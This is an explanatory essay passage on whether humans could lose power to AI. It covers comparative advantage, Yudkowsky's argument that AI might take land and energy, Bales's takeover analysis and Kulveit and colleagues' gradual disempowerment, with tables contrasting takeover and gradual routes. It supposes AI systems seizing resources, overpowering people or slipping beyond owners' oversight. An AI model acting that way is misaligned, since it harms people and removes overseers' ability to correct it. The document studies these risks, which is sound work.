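Human work could remain valuable even if AI were better at everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose an AI and a person can each design machine parts or inspect machines:

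| | Designs per hour | Inspections per hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 20 |
| Person | 1 | 2 |

The AI needs 20 inspections. Doing them itself would take an hour, in which it could have made 100 designs. If it instead gives people two designs per inspection, it can spend that hour designing, hand over 40 designs and keep the other 60. The people receive 40 designs for ten hours of work, in which they could have made only ten themselves. Both sides gain, even though the AI is a hundred times better at designing and ten times better at inspecting.

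This depends on the AI's time being scarce. If one more copy cost $1 an hour to run and did 20 inspections in that hour, nobody would pay more than 5 cents per inspection. A person who did two an hour would earn at most 10 cents an hour. People could still gain from trade, but not enough to live on.

Yudkowsky's more basic objection is that comparative advantage shows only that a stronger party does better by trading with a weaker one than by ignoring it. The stronger party may do better still by taking the weaker one's land and energy, and once these are worth more than the weaker party's labour, trade no longer protects the weaker party.

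A rough calculation suggests that this could happen. About 0.2 hectares of cropland feeds the average person. Solar panels on the same land might supply 20 kilowatts on average, enough for nearly 30 H100 chips, not counting cooling. On Karnofsky's assumptions, those chips could run almost 300 AI workers of human ability. The panels and chips would be expensive at first, but an AI that could build them cheaply would get far more work out of the land by using it for solar power than by using it to feed a person.

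Yudkowsky's objection assumes that the AI could take the land without unacceptable losses. If courts and police still protected human owners, AIs would have to rent it, and the owners could become very rich. So enforceable property rights would protect people much more than comparative advantage would, though people who owned nothing would still be vulnerable.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales writes that an AI might want power over people either to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Both reasons are strongest in what he calls a "Goldilocks zone", where the AI is strong enough to overpower people but still needs their work or fears their resistance. Even there, trade might serve it better, because war is risky and people would have other AIs to help them. Bales also cites research which found that trade between two countries makes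 war between them less likely, but that trade with many partners can make it more likely. An AI that can trade with many other AIs might likewise find people easy to replace.

### When AI's gain is humanity's loss

Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems gain a great deal of power, and asks whether humans would then lose theirs. They wouldn't necessarily, because "power" can mean power over someone or the power to do things. Illegitimate power over someone always comes at that person's expense, but the power to do things need not, as Tarsney also points out. Arguments that AIs would seek power are mostly about the power to do things, so it takes a further argument to conclude that people would have less of it.

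He distinguishes three kinds of loss. AI systems might exercise illegitimate power over people, leave people unable to build decent lives, or take away humanity's influence over civilisation's direction. The last, which he calls disenfranchisement, is closest to domination in the argument from intelligence. People could be disenfranchised and still live comfortably. In one of his examples, humans keep most of the Earth's resources while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy.

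How far the AIs' goals extend affects whether they would seek power at all and largely determines how much people would lose. Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AIs are vastly more capable than people and have unlimited ambitions, but that the arguments for expecting such AIs are speculative.

He mentions, but does not explore, the possibility that many systems with modest goals might together do something none of them intended, much as a swarm of locusts strips a field.

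### Losing control without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. People influence these systems by voting and choosing what to buy, but doing the work also gives them influence, even where nobody asks for their opinion. If AI does the work instead, people lose that influence.

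About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the total. Most people's spending depends on their earnings. If companies replace workers with AI, a smaller share of income goes to people, and businesses have less reason to make what people want. Firms that insist on human oversight may lose out to faster competitors. Students and employers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which would speed up the change. Wages may rise at first and collapse later, so early figures could be misleading.

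Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined all its believers tended to die out with them. AI systems could write, recommend and repeat ideas without human help, so an idea could keep spreading however much it harmed people. Human culture might still flourish but matter less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better means than ever of making and sharing their art but little influence over the states they live in.

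Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to worry that the army will refuse to fire on a crowd. A state that got its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines could ignore its citizens. The closest existing examples are states that live on oil revenue, which are often less accountable to their citizens. Norway is an exception. It was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that are already strong may survive. But Norway still needs people to staff its ministries and its army.

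The obvious fix for a problem in one of these areas can cause trouble in another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they rely for that income on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies can also use their profits to lobby against limits on AI.

People might not recognize any of this as a loss. Suppose the economy grows by 10% a year while the human share of income shrinks by 5% a year. Human income then grows by 4.5% a year (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045). After 50 years it is about nine times as high, but it makes up less than 8% of all income. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become unaffordable.

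The gradual route needs much less than a takeover does:

| Premise | For a takeover | For gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capability | AI is far more capable than humans | AI does most work better or more cheaply than people |
| 2. Power | AI overcomes people's greater resources | People hand over power because AI is useful |
| 3. Goals | At least one AI has reason to subordinate humans | Each AI may simply do what its owner asks |
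| 4. Rivals | No rival or coalition stops it | Competition speeds it up, and people fail to agree on limits |
| 5. Settlement | Taking control beats settling | No AI has to make this choice |

Humans could gradually lose control without a hostile AI, a takeover by a single agent or a decisive battle. Training every AI to obey its user would not be enough to prevent this, because each company might use a perfectly obedient AI to replace its staff.

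### Objections to the gradual route

One objection is that power would go to the owners of AI, not the AI itself. A world run by a few thousand shareholders might be terrible, but humans would still control it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that owners may lose control of systems too fast and complex for them to oversee. They also cite Beren Millidge's argument that wealth doesn't protect its owners during rapid growth. Millidge's example is English landowners, who lost power to industrialists despite starting out far richer. But the industrialists wanted power for themselves, unlike an AI that only follows orders, so the comparison supports the argument only if AIs have aims of their own or if owners stop giving real orders.

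Distrust may also slow the process. Grace expects employers to hesitate before giving an important job to a system whose values they cannot check. This protection would weaken as AI became more capable than people or built up a good record.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two gradual scenarios, one by Kulveit and colleagues and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose power. The assumption matters most for Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which AI slowly undermines economic and political systems until a shock makes them collapse. A society weakened in this way might struggle to build chip factories and power stations, so AI progress could stall before the collapse. The objection applies less to the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, in which the economy can keep growing while people lose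 their influence over it.

The most hopeful objection is that a slow process gives people time to react. If they had an independent 30% chance in each decade of agreeing to reverse the trend, the chance of failing for five decades would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Governments have restricted profitable practices before, including child labour. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and limiting what AIs can own. The last measure conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs property rights, which would make war less attractive but could also let AIs buy up the economy peacefully.

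But the chances in different decades are linked, because a reform that fails in one decade may be harder to achieve in the next. Workers can now put pressure on employers by striking, and soldiers can put pressure on governments by refusing orders, because their work is needed. Each job that AI takes over weakens that pressure. Competition also makes reform harder, because a country that limits AI on its own may fall behind those that don't.

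A country can rely on AI without yet being dominated by it. If AI runs its hospitals and tax offices, the country still controls its future as long as its citizens can vote to change the system and the AI will then obey. It has lost control once such a vote would have no effect, and people might not find this out until they tried to change the system.
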